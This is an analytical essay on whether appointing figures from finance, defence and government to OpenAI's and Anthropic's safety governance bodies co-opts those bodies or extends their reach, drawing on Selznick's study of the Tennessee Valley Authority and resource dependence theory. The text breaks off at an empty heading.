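# Do Board Appointments Co-opt AI Safety Oversight or Extend Its Reach?

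## The question and the bodies it concerns

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, each answer to a small group with formal power over the company's safety decisions or over who makes them. Such a group, whether a board, a committee or a trust, can be called a safety governance body. Many of these bodies' members have come from defence, finance and government. They include a retired general who ran the US National Security Agency and a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Research on organisations offers two accounts of what such appointments do. Outsiders may bring the overseers information, support and standing. The newcomers may also turn the overseers towards the interests of their former fields, a process sociologists call cooptation.

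Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) in July 2026. The Trust's members elect most of the company's directors. Anthropic announced that Bernanke would also contribute to its economic research, and that trustees hold no equity and take no share of its profits.

If the appointment extends what the Trust can do, the Trust should get better at judging what Anthropic's executives tell it about jobs and markets, and should start requesting information it had not thought to ask for before. Economists and officials should take it more seriously, which would matter most if it ever had to remove a director against the founders' wishes. Its view of the worst dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon, should stay about the same.

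Cooptation would mainly benefit Anthropic, which would gain credibility with investors and officials from a central banker's name. The Trust would spend more time on economic disruption and less on catastrophe, and would come to accept whatever level of risk bankers and financial officials find tolerable. It would increasingly elect the kind of directors Wall Street would have picked.

The July timing of the appointment is weak evidence of why it was made. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June, so a sceptic could think the appointment was made to please investors. But a funding round in May had valued the company at $965 billion, and a company that large may simply need an economist among its overseers. The two explanations imply different behaviour by the Trust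 afterwards.

### Directors, trustees and the companies they oversee

A corporation's board of directors hires and supervises the chief executive. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them for breach of duty, and directors often receive part of their pay in shares. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it argued that these mechanisms all push directors towards the shareholders' financial interests. The general public, which would suffer much of the harm if a powerful AI system went wrong, has no comparable means of influencing them.

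A board committee is a small group of directors that the full board assigns to a particular job, such as checking the accounts. Some committees can make decisions while others can only recommend them, so it is hard to tell from a committee's name how much power it has.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI and Anthropic both have this legal form. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, their duty to shareholders obliged them to sell because his offer was so far above the company's value. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other things. But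 the company has wide discretion over how to measure its own benefit to society, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders.

Both companies have therefore given a separate body the power to choose all or most of their directors. At OpenAI, that body is a controlling nonprofit, which has no owners, must pursue a charitable mission and governs the company by appointing its board. At Anthropic, it is a group of trustees. A trustee holds property for someone else or, as here, for a purpose, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes as mirroring the company's own. The property is a single share that carries the right to elect directors but no claim on profits.

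### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted its current structure in October 2025. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. After the reorganisation, the two boards had nearly the same members. A director who sat on both could approve a commercial plan for the company and then oversee that approval for the Foundation.

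The exception was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, who sat only on the Foundation's board. He also chaired the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. This power is more direct than any that Anthropic's trustees hold, because the committee can stop a particular product.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Trust elects four directors and a general vote of shareholders elects three, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public; Anthropic's took place in November 2026.) The seven co-founders own a special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so together they can fill those three seats however other shareholders vote. Amazon and Google, which own about 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the stock, have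 no vote on general matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that people who bought shares on the market generally cannot affect the election of directors.

Anthropic is an unusually useful case because no bank, supplier or outside investor can now elect its own candidate to the board, so a new director from finance or defence is there because the trustees or the founders wanted that person. Outsiders can still apply pressure in other ways. For instance, suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing, although Zinner cautions that this does not show that anyone has used those rights as leverage.

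The Trust's appointees also became a majority of the board only recently, and they soon lost that majority. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given Trust-appointed directors a majority. One of those directors, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned in May, which left the Trust's appointees with three of the six filled seats. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties.

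Accounts differ on what the Trust can do besides elect directors. A Wall Street Journal story, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the Trust could block important company decisions, on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to notice of certain major actions. After Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to investors, Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reported that the prospectus denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The narrower description is probably right because it comes from the legal filing. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concluded from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

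Of the first five trustees, whom Anthropic's board chose in 2023, only Neil Buddy Shah remains. The others included Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, yet none of the four present trustees made a career in it. Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is a fair description of its membership, but the change in members does not by itself show that the trustees act differently.

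The table lists Anthropic's trustees as of November 2026 and its directors as of October 2026. The OpenAI rows list the members after Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, resigned in November 2025.

| Member | Position | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | OpenAI, both boards (chair) | Software executive, former co-head of Salesforce |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI, both boards | Chief executive of OpenAI |
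| Adam D'Angelo | OpenAI, both boards; safety committee | Co-founder of Quora |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | OpenAI, both boards | Physician, former head of the Gates Foundation |
| Zico Kolter | OpenAI, Foundation board; safety committee (chair) | Professor of machine learning, Carnegie Mellon |
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI, both boards; safety committee | Retired general, former director of the National Security Agency |
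| Adebayo Ogunlesi | OpenAI, both boards | Banker and infrastructure investor |
| Nicole Seligman | OpenAI, both boards; safety committee | Lawyer, former Sony executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic, board (chair) | Co-founder and president of Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, board | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Yasmin Razavi | Anthropic, board (investors' seat before the IPO) | Venture capital investor |
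| Reed Hastings | Anthropic, board (Trust seat) | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic, board (Trust seat) | Former finance chief of Microsoft, former White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic, board (Trust seat) | Physician, chief executive of Novartis |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Anthropic, Trust (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Anthropic, Trust | Head of a national security think tank, former government official |
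| Ben Bernanke | Anthropic, Trust | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Anthropic, Trust | Harvard physicist, adviser to the US government on defence science |

One seat on Anthropic's board and one on the Trust were empty at those dates.

Other leading developers offer less to study because they have no separate body that can put a public mission ahead of the owners. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, and its internal safety councils consist of the company's own staff. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk controls xAI, which gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. Directors at these companies may well come from finance or government, but they sit on ordinary boards. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) counted only three companies that had ever installed a separate body to protect a public mission inside a for-profit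 business: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

### Votes, advice and jobs

Only some of the prominent outsiders around an AI company have a vote. Directors vote on the company's decisions and on who runs it, and trustees vote on who the directors are. Advisers have neither power, and executives can ignore their advice. In 2025, for example, Anthropic set up a national security advisory council of former politicians and officials, who can advise the company but have no vote.

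A staff job is different again, because an employee takes instructions from the executives whom the overseers are supposed to check. Kahn reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The move kept his expertise at Anthropic but removed it from the Trust. Whatever his reasons, the possibility of such a move could also make other trustees more reluctant to offend the company.

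Bernanke has a vote on the Trust, where his role is to check Anthropic, and he also helps the company by advising on its economic research. Better research on employment from Anthropic would suggest that his advice was good, but it would be very weak evidence about whether the Trust had become a stronger check.

### Reach and reorientation

Reach is the range of decisions an oversight body can affect, together with the information and outside support it has for doing so. Much of this is observable, at least in principle. An observer can list the decisions on which the body has a vote, a veto or a right to be notified, and compare the list before and after an appointment. The observer can also check whether members see a safety report before or after a launch, and whether they can commission their own tests. Outside support is harder to measure, and shows mostly in disputes with management,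 when officials, employees or journalists take the body's side or stay quiet.

The reach of oversight can grow while the formal rules stay the same. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A trustee who understands what the recipient could do with the model can object before the transfer, while one who lacks that knowledge might do nothing with the same notice.

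Reorientation is a lasting change in what an oversight body treats as its task or as acceptable, in the direction of a constituency's interests. A constituency here means an outside group whose money, permission, business or approval the organisation needs, such as the military, banks or a government. A change counts as lasting only if the new standard holds at the next comparable decision, so one concession under a deadline would not qualify. The evidence is stronger if the standard still holds after the appointee has left. The change might appear in a rewritten mandate, in the agenda or in the amount of risk the body accepts before a release. An observer has to say beforehand what the constituency wants, because otherwise almost any change could be interpreted as capture.

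A committee may also relax a rule because a new member has correctly shown that the danger was smaller than everyone thought. From outside, this learning looks just like reorientation. A series of decisions can help to distinguish the two, because someone who brings only knowledge should sometimes make the committee stricter, including on matters where the member's former colleagues would prefer leniency. If every shift suits those colleagues, cooptation becomes the more likely explanation.

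One appointment can both co-opt oversight and extend its reach. Anthropic introduced Fontaine as a trustee with experience at the National Security Council, in the State Department and on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Someone with that career could explain to the other trustees how a hostile state might steal a model, and could help them get access to officials. The same person could also, without bad intent, lead the other trustees to regard military use of the company's models as an ordinary part of its mission. The Trust would then have more reach and a different sense of its task, so proof of greater reach would not be evidence against co-optation. Most of the direct evidence on either point would be in minutes and briefings, which neither company publishes.

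## What cooptation means: the Tennessee Valley Authority

Philip Selznick, an American sociologist, developed the idea of cooptation in the 1940s while studying the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that built dams, sold electricity and helped farmers in parts of seven southern states. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he defined it as an organisation taking new people or groups into its leadership "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*). Because the definition includes the motive, a board that recruits a banker only because nobody else on it can read a balance sheet is not practising cooptation in Selznick's sense.

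### Why organisations need allies

Selznick had set out the general theory in a 1948 article, "Foundations of the Theory of Organization". An organisation is formally a tool, with a division of labour and a chain of command, but its staff have loyalties and interests that their job descriptions leave out, so managers need their consent as well as their obedience. Similarly, an agency can have full legal authority over a region while landowners and farm leaders control whether anyone there cooperates with it. Selznick called this kind of influence social power, and he thought that leaders who lose touch with it are in danger whatever their legal authority.

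He therefore explained much of what organisations do by a few standing needs, such as security against outside forces and continuity of policy. Leaders meet these needs by making commitments to people who can help or hurt them, and each commitment narrows their later choices, often in ways nobody foresaw. Once leaders rely on an ally for help with one problem, they can't easily ignore that ally's opinions about other problems.

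### How the agency won its farm allies

Congress founded the TVA in 1933. Asterisk's *The First Prophet of Abundance* recounts that income per person in the valley was then around half the national average and that floods were constant. The agency was a public corporation outside every government department. This made it independent, but it had no parent department to defend it and no local organisation of its own.

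Two groups could seriously harm the Tennessee Valley Authority. The first was private power companies, which expected public electricity to end their monopoly. In 1934, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Tennessee Valley Authority*, shareholders of the Alabama Power Company sued, arguing that the agency was unconstitutional. The second was the farm establishment. Each state had a land-grant college, a public university that taught and researched agriculture. Its extension service sent agents into the counties to advise farmers. The American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful lobby whose members were mostly better-off farmers, had developed around these agents. A federal agency with its own farm advisers would have competed with the colleges, their agents and the Farm Bureau.

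One of the TVA's three directors, Harcourt Morgan, already belonged to this world. He was president of the University of Tennessee and had been its dean of agriculture. When the directors divided the work in 1933, he took the farm programme and David Lilienthal, a lawyer, took electricity. The chairman, Arthur Morgan, an engineer unrelated to Harcourt, took the dams and much of the planning.

The agency made fertiliser at a munitions plant it had inherited from the First World War, and it needed a way to get the fertiliser onto farms. The directors left this work to the colleges and paid for the extra employees, rather than hiring a field staff of their own. County agents supervised demonstration farms, whose owners got the fertiliser below the market price. In return the owners farmed by the colleges' methods, kept records and let their neighbours come and look. In 1948, 11,676 of the valley's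 farms were demonstration farms, out of about 305,000.

Lilienthal presented the arrangement as democracy at the grass roots, with a federal agency working through the people's own institutions. Selznick thought this was misleading, because the colleges did not speak for everyone in the valley. He wrote, in a passage Betz quotes, that it was "ideologically convenient" for the agency to identify the existing institutions with the people.

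In Selznick's account, the directors got protection for the electricity programme in return. The Farm Bureau and the colleges defended the agency in Washington, and Lilienthal could fight the power companies without also fighting the farm lobby. This protection mattered because electricity became most of what the agency did. By mid-1957 the TVA had earned a net $413.4 million from power, while everything else had cost it a net $175.8 million. American Heritage's *TVA It Ain't What It Used to Be* describes how the agency won the last of its major fights for survival in the 1950s and became the country's largest utility.

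### What the agency gave up

The farm leaders gained a say over much more than fertiliser, mainly through the agency's own agricultural staff. These staff had close ties to the colleges and argued for the colleges' positions in internal disputes.

One such dispute was over how much land to buy around reservoirs. At its first reservoirs the agency bought a wide belt that it could use for forests, parks and erosion control. The agricultural staff objected to taking farmland out of private ownership, and they prevailed over the agency's foresters and planners. At later reservoirs the TVA bought little more than the land it was going to flood. Private owners near the new shoreline could then keep the rise in land values that public money had created.

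Conservation changed too. The framers of the TVA's founding act had expected it to restore the land as well as control the river, but around 1950 more than 4 million of the valley's 8 million acres of cropland were still seriously or critically eroded. Elsewhere, the Department of Agriculture's Soil Conservation Service worked on erosion through soil conservation districts, local bodies with elected officials. The colleges and the Farm Bureau saw these districts as rivals to the county agents. The TVA declined to promote them and, according to Selznick, tried to keep the Service out of the valley altogether. By 1950 all the valley counties in Alabama had districts anyway, but only some of those in North Carolina and Tennessee did. The TVA and the Service still had no agreement to work together.

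The TVA also excluded the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor farmers and helped tenants buy land, from its farm programme. Selznick found this politically paradoxical, because the TVA and the two agencies it excluded all came out of President Roosevelt's New Deal and had many of the same supporters, yet the TVA sided with a lobby that was attacking the other two.

Tenants and Black farmers, whom the county agents served least, lost the most. A demonstration farm helps neighbours who can afford to copy it, and the Soil Conservation Service maintained that most farmers would not adopt all the necessary methods without technical help on their own land. Tenants often had no land of their own to improve. Black farmers had a further disadvantage because the TVA worked with the white land-grant colleges and left out the separate Black ones. *TVA and Black Americans* (Grant, 1989)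 examines the agency's treatment of its Black employees and clients in a region that segregated education, jobs and social services. By choosing to work through the region's existing institutions, the directors also accepted their segregation.

### Formal and informal cooptation

Selznick called the deal with the farm leaders informal cooptation, in which an outside group gets a real say over policy in return for its support, often without any announcement. In what he called formal cooptation, by contrast, outsiders get visible positions and share the responsibility for power but not the power itself.

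The TVA practised formal cooptation with ordinary farmers. It encouraged them to join local associations that helped run the demonstration programme, and cooperatives that distributed electricity. Members went to meetings, spread information and did some routine work, but the county agents and the TVA's managers kept control of the important decisions. The number of committees made power in the valley look more widely shared than it was.

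The quiet arrangement shifted power and the visible one did not, mainly because of what each group could withhold from the TVA. Individual farmers were scattered and could not threaten the agency's budget. The agency needed them to accept its programmes as legitimate and to help carry them out, and for that it was enough for people to see farmers taking part. The Farm Bureau and the colleges could block the agency in Congress and in the counties. They already had standing of their own and had no use for a symbolic role, so the directors had to offer them influence over decisions.

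Unlike formal cooptation, which is useless unless people know about it, informal cooptation works better when few people do. If the directors had announced that the Farm Bureau's allies could veto conservation policy, other groups would have demanded a veto too, and the agency could hardly have kept claiming to serve the whole valley.

A board seat can involve either kind of cooptation, so the title alone is not enough to tell which is happening. Harcourt Morgan held a very public post with a vote, and he used it to move policy towards the colleges. Another director with the same vote could serve for years without changing anything.

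### Who changes whom

Selznick's definition of cooptation describes what an organisation does and why, but not who ends up persuading whom. It therefore covers the everyday meaning of the word, in which critics take positions inside an organisation, come to see its difficulties from the inside, and eventually stop complaining. It also covers the TVA's case, in which the farm leaders kept their opinions and the agency changed.

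His later study, *The Organizational Weapon*, examines communist parties, which also needed outside groups such as trade unions but tried to avoid sharing any decisions with them. The parties sent disciplined members into these groups to take them over from within. Betz explains that a member who worked inside another group might come to put that group's interests above the party's. The same could happen to a constituency that gets one of its people onto an oversight board. A banker who joins might end up defending the board's caution to other bankers, which would extend the board's reach.

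Several features of the TVA case help explain why the colleges and the Farm Bureau gained influence over the agency. They had their own money, staff and members, and would have carried on without the TVA. The agency needed their help year after year, so it could not ignore them once it had their support. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik later built a general theory of organisations on this kind of dependence. Lilienthal also cared less about farm policy than about electricity, and leaders who must give something up will usually give up what they care about least, even if it matters a great deal to the people the organisation is supposed to serve.

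### Disputes over the evidence

Organisation theorists still return to Selznick's book. *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018), for example, reconsiders it alongside other classics of the field. But his reading of the TVA's history is open to several objections.

The electricity programme may have survived for other reasons. The Tennessee Encyclopedia calls the private power interests the most serious challenge from outside. The TVA lost the first ruling in the Alabama shareholders' case but won on appeal, and in 1936 the Supreme Court upheld its right to sell power. Cheap electricity also won it supporters who had no connection with the colleges. In Selznick's defence, a court ruling could not stop Congress from cutting the agency's budget or rewriting its founding act, and the political fights went on for almost two decades after the case. Still, at the start of the 1960s nobody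 had published a proper analysis of who supported and opposed the TVA in Congress. Selznick had relied largely on interviews and documents from inside the agency, which are much better evidence of how its staff argued than of why congressmen voted for or against it.

Colignon's *Power Plays* explains the TVA's development over the same period through conflict, including the manoeuvres of a network of people with shared policy aims. According to Parker-Gwin's review of the book, Colignon objects to Selznick's evolutionary view that organisations arise by gradually adapting to their surroundings. Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* describes a quarrel among the agency's leaders that lasted about six years and came to a head in 1938, when Roosevelt removed Arthur Morgan. According to the Tennessee Encyclopedia, Morgan's departure severely weakened the TVA as a planner. Some of the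 retreat from planning that looks like a concession to farmers may therefore have happened because the director who most wanted planning lost his job. But his removal would not explain why the agency tried to keep out the Soil Conservation Service, an issue that mattered much more to the colleges than to Lilienthal.

The timing also fits Selznick's account poorly. Roosevelt put Harcourt Morgan on the board at the beginning, so the TVA did not start with a settled farm policy that newcomers later replaced. The best evidence of a real shift is in land policy, where the agency later changed what it did.

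Many critics also complained that Selznick treated organisations as if they were living things with needs of their own. Betz agrees that Selznick's writing contains ample evidence of this, but thinks it is a problem only when it gets in the way of clear questions. It mostly doesn't here, because "the TVA needed security" can be restated as "the directors feared that Congress would cut their budget" and the rest of the argument still holds.

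The hardest objection is that the TVA's farm policy may have been right. The agency argued that many farmers were so poor that conservation work on their land would not last unless their incomes rose first, which was a good reason to begin with fertiliser. The directors may have learned this from the colleges, but the pattern of their decisions counts against that explanation. Better knowledge of soil might justify a preference for fertiliser, but not leaving out the Black colleges or shutting out an agency that lent money to tenants. The pattern has exceptions, since the TVA bought large areas of steep land to protect its reservoirs, and by 1950 it was trying fuller conservation programmes in a few small watersheds. Selznick made a strong case that the TVA's farm policy moved towards the colleges' interests, and a weaker one that the TVA accepted this shift to secure its electricity programme.

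### Signs of cooptation

The TVA's history suggests some signs an observer could look for in any oversight body. The first two would indicate formal cooptation, and the others informal.

- Leaders publicise an appointment mainly to people who doubt their right to decide, as the TVA did with its farmers' associations.
- The new members explain decisions and help to carry them out, but nobody can point to a decision that they changed.
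- The body hands a constituency a task that it could have done itself, and then depends on that constituency to keep the task going.
- Concessions spread to subjects that had nothing to do with the original deal. The TVA needed help with fertiliser and ended up changing how much land it bought.
- The body starts to shut out the constituency's rivals, including groups that share its own aims.
- Staff with ties to the constituency win most of the internal disputes that affect it, even against colleagues with relevant expertise.
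- Leaders begin to speak of the constituency as if it were the public, and people outside it get less from the body than they did before or than its founders promised.

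## What a board seat exchanges: the theory of resource dependence

Selznick studied one agency and its allies, whereas Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, tried to explain how organisations behave in general. They began from the fact that no organisation produces everything it needs, so each must get money, materials, staff and permission from other organisations, which have their own aims. Whoever controls something vital can ask for something in return. These demands often conflict, so satisfying one group limits what managers can later offer another. This is the core of resource dependence theory, which treats a board seat as one of the things managers can offer.

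### What makes a resource critical

TheorizeIt's *Resource dependency theory* lists three factors behind the power that a resource gives its holder: how important the resource is, whether there are alternatives to it, and how much discretion the holder has over it.

A resource can be more important than its cost suggests. A data centre's connection to the electricity grid may cost far less than its chips, but the chips are useless without it. Alternatives weaken a resource's holder, since a company that can rent computing power from four suppliers can refuse an unreasonable demand from one of them. Discretion strengthens the holder. An official who can refuse a license on grounds of national security has much more power over applicants than one who must by law license everyone who meets published conditions.

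The resources can be money and physical goods, information, or legitimacy, which is other people's belief that an organisation is behaving properly. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) says Pfeffer and Salancik thought legitimacy mattered mainly when the group conferring it also controlled information or material resources. If that is right, an AI company has more reason to seek a defence ministry's approval than a moral philosopher's, because the ministry can also buy the company's products or restrict them. Safety researchers would fall in between, because their approval gives them bargaining power to the extent that engineers refuse to work for a company the researchers distrust.

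An organisation's dependence on outsiders also affects who has influence inside it. Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory* adapts a diagram from Pfeffer and Salancik in which an uncertain environment affects the distribution of power within the organisation, which affects the choice of executives and, through them, what the organisation does. The people who can deal with the most pressing outside demand gain power over their colleagues. A lab that depends on government contracts will probably listen carefully to whoever on its board understands the government, even on subjects where that person knows no more than anyone else.

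### What a seat brings and what it costs

Hillman, Withers and Collins (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, organise their review around five ways to reduce dependence: mergers, joint ventures and similar arrangements, boards of directors, political action, and changes of chief executive. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, summarise the theory as advice to managers to choose the least constraining option that works. Adding a second supplier hardly constrains a company, and joining a trade association constrains it only a little. An alliance is a bigger commitment, giving the other side a board seat is riskier still, and a merger is the most constraining.

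Pfeffer and Salancik expected a company to benefit in several ways from giving an outside group a board seat. The new director gives advice and carries information in both directions, so the company hears early about policy changes and the group hears about the company's difficulties before they become a crisis. The group may give the company more support, such as contracts or credit, because someone with a seat acquires a stake in the company's survival. The director's name also makes the company look respectable to third parties.

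This reasoning fits a serving representative best. A retired general cannot commit the ministry to anything, and may have only friends there and a good understanding of how it makes decisions. Davis and Cobb's examples nevertheless include former senators and cabinet members, who bring contacts to companies that rely on government contracts and signal that those companies are legitimate.

In return, the company gives up some of its independence, which Davis and Cobb call "trading sovereignty for support". An outsider now hears its plans and votes on them.

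Drees and Heugens's *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* pooled 147 studies and found that ties such as shared directors, alliances and mergers gave organisations more autonomy on average, meaning more freedom to use internal resources without regard to what partners want. This finding need not contradict the point above, because a company can lose freedom on one subject and gain it on another. The TVA gave way on farm policy and gained more freedom over electricity. An AI company might accept a general's views on military use and then find that officials leave the rest of its business alone, in which case its executives would have more autonomy but its safety overseers might have less.

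### Power as the other side's dependence

Pfeffer and Salancik took their account of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined A's dependence on B by two quantities. It rises with how much A wants the things B can provide, and falls with how easily A could get them elsewhere, counting the cost of switching. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and Emerson equated it with B's dependence on A:

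power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

It follows that people have power only in relation to someone else. A general may have great influence over a company that needs defence contracts and none over one that doesn't. Power also exists when nobody is using it, so a ministry that has never asked a lab for anything may still be able to influence what the lab does. In Emerson's account, power can also extend beyond the subject of the exchange. A person who depends on someone for affection may follow them into crime, and a lab that depends on a ministry for contracts may give way to it on safety testing.

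Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable, and described four changes that would make them more equal. Each has an equivalent for a lab that needs a ministry more than the ministry needs it:

- The lab can want less from the ministry, for instance by giving up defence work.
- It can find other customers.
- It can make the ministry value the relationship more. Emerson called this giving status, and a prestigious board seat is a good example.
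- It can leave the ministry with fewer alternatives, for instance by agreeing with rival labs that all of them will insist on the same safety conditions.

The weaker side can also leave the inequality alone and change its own values until the stronger side's demands no longer hurt. Emerson called this cost reduction, and it is the part of his theory closest to reorientation. Suppose a safety committee objects to a military use of the company's model, loses, and over the next year comes to think that such uses were always part of the mission. The committee is more comfortable, but it will have no more bargaining power than before when the next demand comes.

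### Imbalance and mutual dependence

Pfeffer and Salancik used the single word "interdependence" for two things that Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, separated. Power imbalance is the difference between the two sides' dependence on each other. Mutual dependence is the sum:

power imbalance = | dependence of A on B − dependence of B on A |

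mutual dependence = dependence of A on B + dependence of B on A

Emerson already had both ideas. He defined a power advantage as the difference between two parties' dependence on each other, and the cohesion of their relationship as the average. Casciaro and Piskorski added the argument that the two have opposite effects on whether an organisation can absorb whoever constrains it. They tested this on mergers and acquisitions between industries among US public companies from 1985 to 2000, and found that mutual dependence was a key driver of mergers and that power imbalance was an obstacle.

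When two companies have unequal power, the weaker one has the most to gain from a merger, but the stronger one would have to consent and would lose its advantage. If each needs the other badly, the weaker company has something to bargain with, which Gulati and Sytch (2007) describe as a greater ability to deal with a powerful partner's resistance.

An invented lab and defence ministry show how the two numbers work. Rate how important each side's contribution is to the other from 0 to 10, and multiply by the fraction that the other could not replace. (The multiplication is a simplification, because Emerson left the exact formula to be settled by evidence.)

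At first, the ministry's contracts and permits are worth 8 to the lab. The lab could not replace three quarters of them, so its dependence on the ministry is 6. The lab's model is worth 10 to the ministry. The ministry could get half of what the model does from other companies, so its dependence on the lab is 5.

The ministry then approves rival models that can do nine tenths of the work, so its dependence on the lab falls to 1. Meanwhile, the lab loses its commercial customers and the ministry's support becomes both essential and irreplaceable, so the lab's dependence rises to 10. The table adds a third case, in which neither side depends much on the other.

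| Case | Lab's dependence on ministry | Ministry's dependence on lab | Power imbalance | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly balanced | 6 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Lopsided | 10 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Weak tie | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A lab and a ministry can't merge, but they could sign a long-term agreement in which the ministry guarantees contracts and nominates a director. If Casciaro and Piskorski's result carries over, such an agreement is most likely in the nearly balanced case, where both sides would suffer from a break and the lab can insist on terms such as a right to reject the ministry's nominee. In the lopsided case, the lab wants the agreement more than it does in the balanced case, but the ministry has little reason to give up its freedom to change suppliers. In the weak case, neither side would bother. The balanced and lopsided cases have the same mutual dependence, and the balanced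 and weak cases have the same imbalance, so predicting an agreement requires both measures.

Unlike a merger, an ordinary board appointment doesn't need the other side's consent, so the lab can appoint a retired general without asking the ministry. An imbalance of power is then no obstacle, and a desperate lab might be especially keen to make the appointment. But what it gets is probably worth less, because the ministry has promised nothing. The ministry can also get what it wants from such a lab by asking, without needing a friend on the board. If the lab's safety policy softened after the general arrived, an observer could easily blame the general for a change that the contracts would have produced anyway.

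The wider evidence fits this distinction. Drees and Heugens found that dependence leads to more ties between organisations, whether researchers measure it as imbalance or as mutual dependence. The 147 studies they analysed cover ties such as shared directors and alliances, which are much easier to end than a merger, so a stronger party has less reason to refuse them. Casciaro and Piskorski's result is therefore a better guide to when a ministry will bind itself to a lab than to when a lab will recruit a former ministry employee.

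### Evidence that seats bring resources

In 1972 Pfeffer studied a random sample of 80 companies outside finance and found that the size and make-up of their boards varied with measures of how much each company needed to co-opt outside groups. He then used this pattern to estimate what board each company "should" have had, and found that companies whose boards were further from the estimate tended to do worse than was normal in their industries.

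The first result is more convincing than the second. Pfeffer estimated the optimal board statistically, and poor performance may be the cause of an unusual board, for instance if lenders to a struggling company have demanded seats.

In 2005, the management researcher Amy Hillman studied former politicians on company boards. Davis and Cobb report that she found more of them in heavily regulated industries than elsewhere, and some evidence that companies with such directors performed better financially. She inferred that the politicians brought information and access. That is plausible, but this kind of comparison cannot rule out that successful companies find it easier to attract well-known people.

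*Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2009) offers a sharper test, using share prices. It used directors' political histories to classify companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, by their Republican or Democratic connections. When a company announced the nomination of a politically connected director, its shares rose more than general market movements would explain. After the Republicans won the presidency in 2000, companies with Republican connections gained value and those with Democratic connections lost it. PLANSPONSOR's *Political "Connections"*, a trade-press report, put the changes at nearly 3 per cent in each direction seven days after the election.

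Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may overestimate the value of a former senator on the board. Government contracts are a more direct measure of the resources a company gains. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) examines contracts around the 1994 election, when control of both houses of Congress changed hands. Companies whose boards had ties to the winning party received significantly more in procurement contracts afterwards, while those with ties to the losing party received significantly less. The difference remained after controlling for industry and several other company characteristics.

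The defence evidence is the most relevant to AI companies. Ağca and Igan (2015) studied US military contracts before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led to a sudden rise in defence spending. Contracts nearly doubled in size for firms that lobbied or had politically connected boards, but grew by less than 10 per cent for other firms. The study found no similar effect at other federal agencies, which suggests that connections are most valuable when an agency has a lot of new money to spend.

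A later version, *The Lion's Share*, gives a smaller figure. Firms that lobbied received about a third more in defence contracts than firms that did not, and the evidence for board connections was similar. The additional contracts went mostly to firms with limited ability to support the Pentagon efficiently, and mostly where contracts received less scrutiny. *The Lion's Share* concludes that political connections explain the results better than merit does, though not completely. The additional contracts still benefit a company's shareholders, but they are closer to a loss for the public.

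### Which came first

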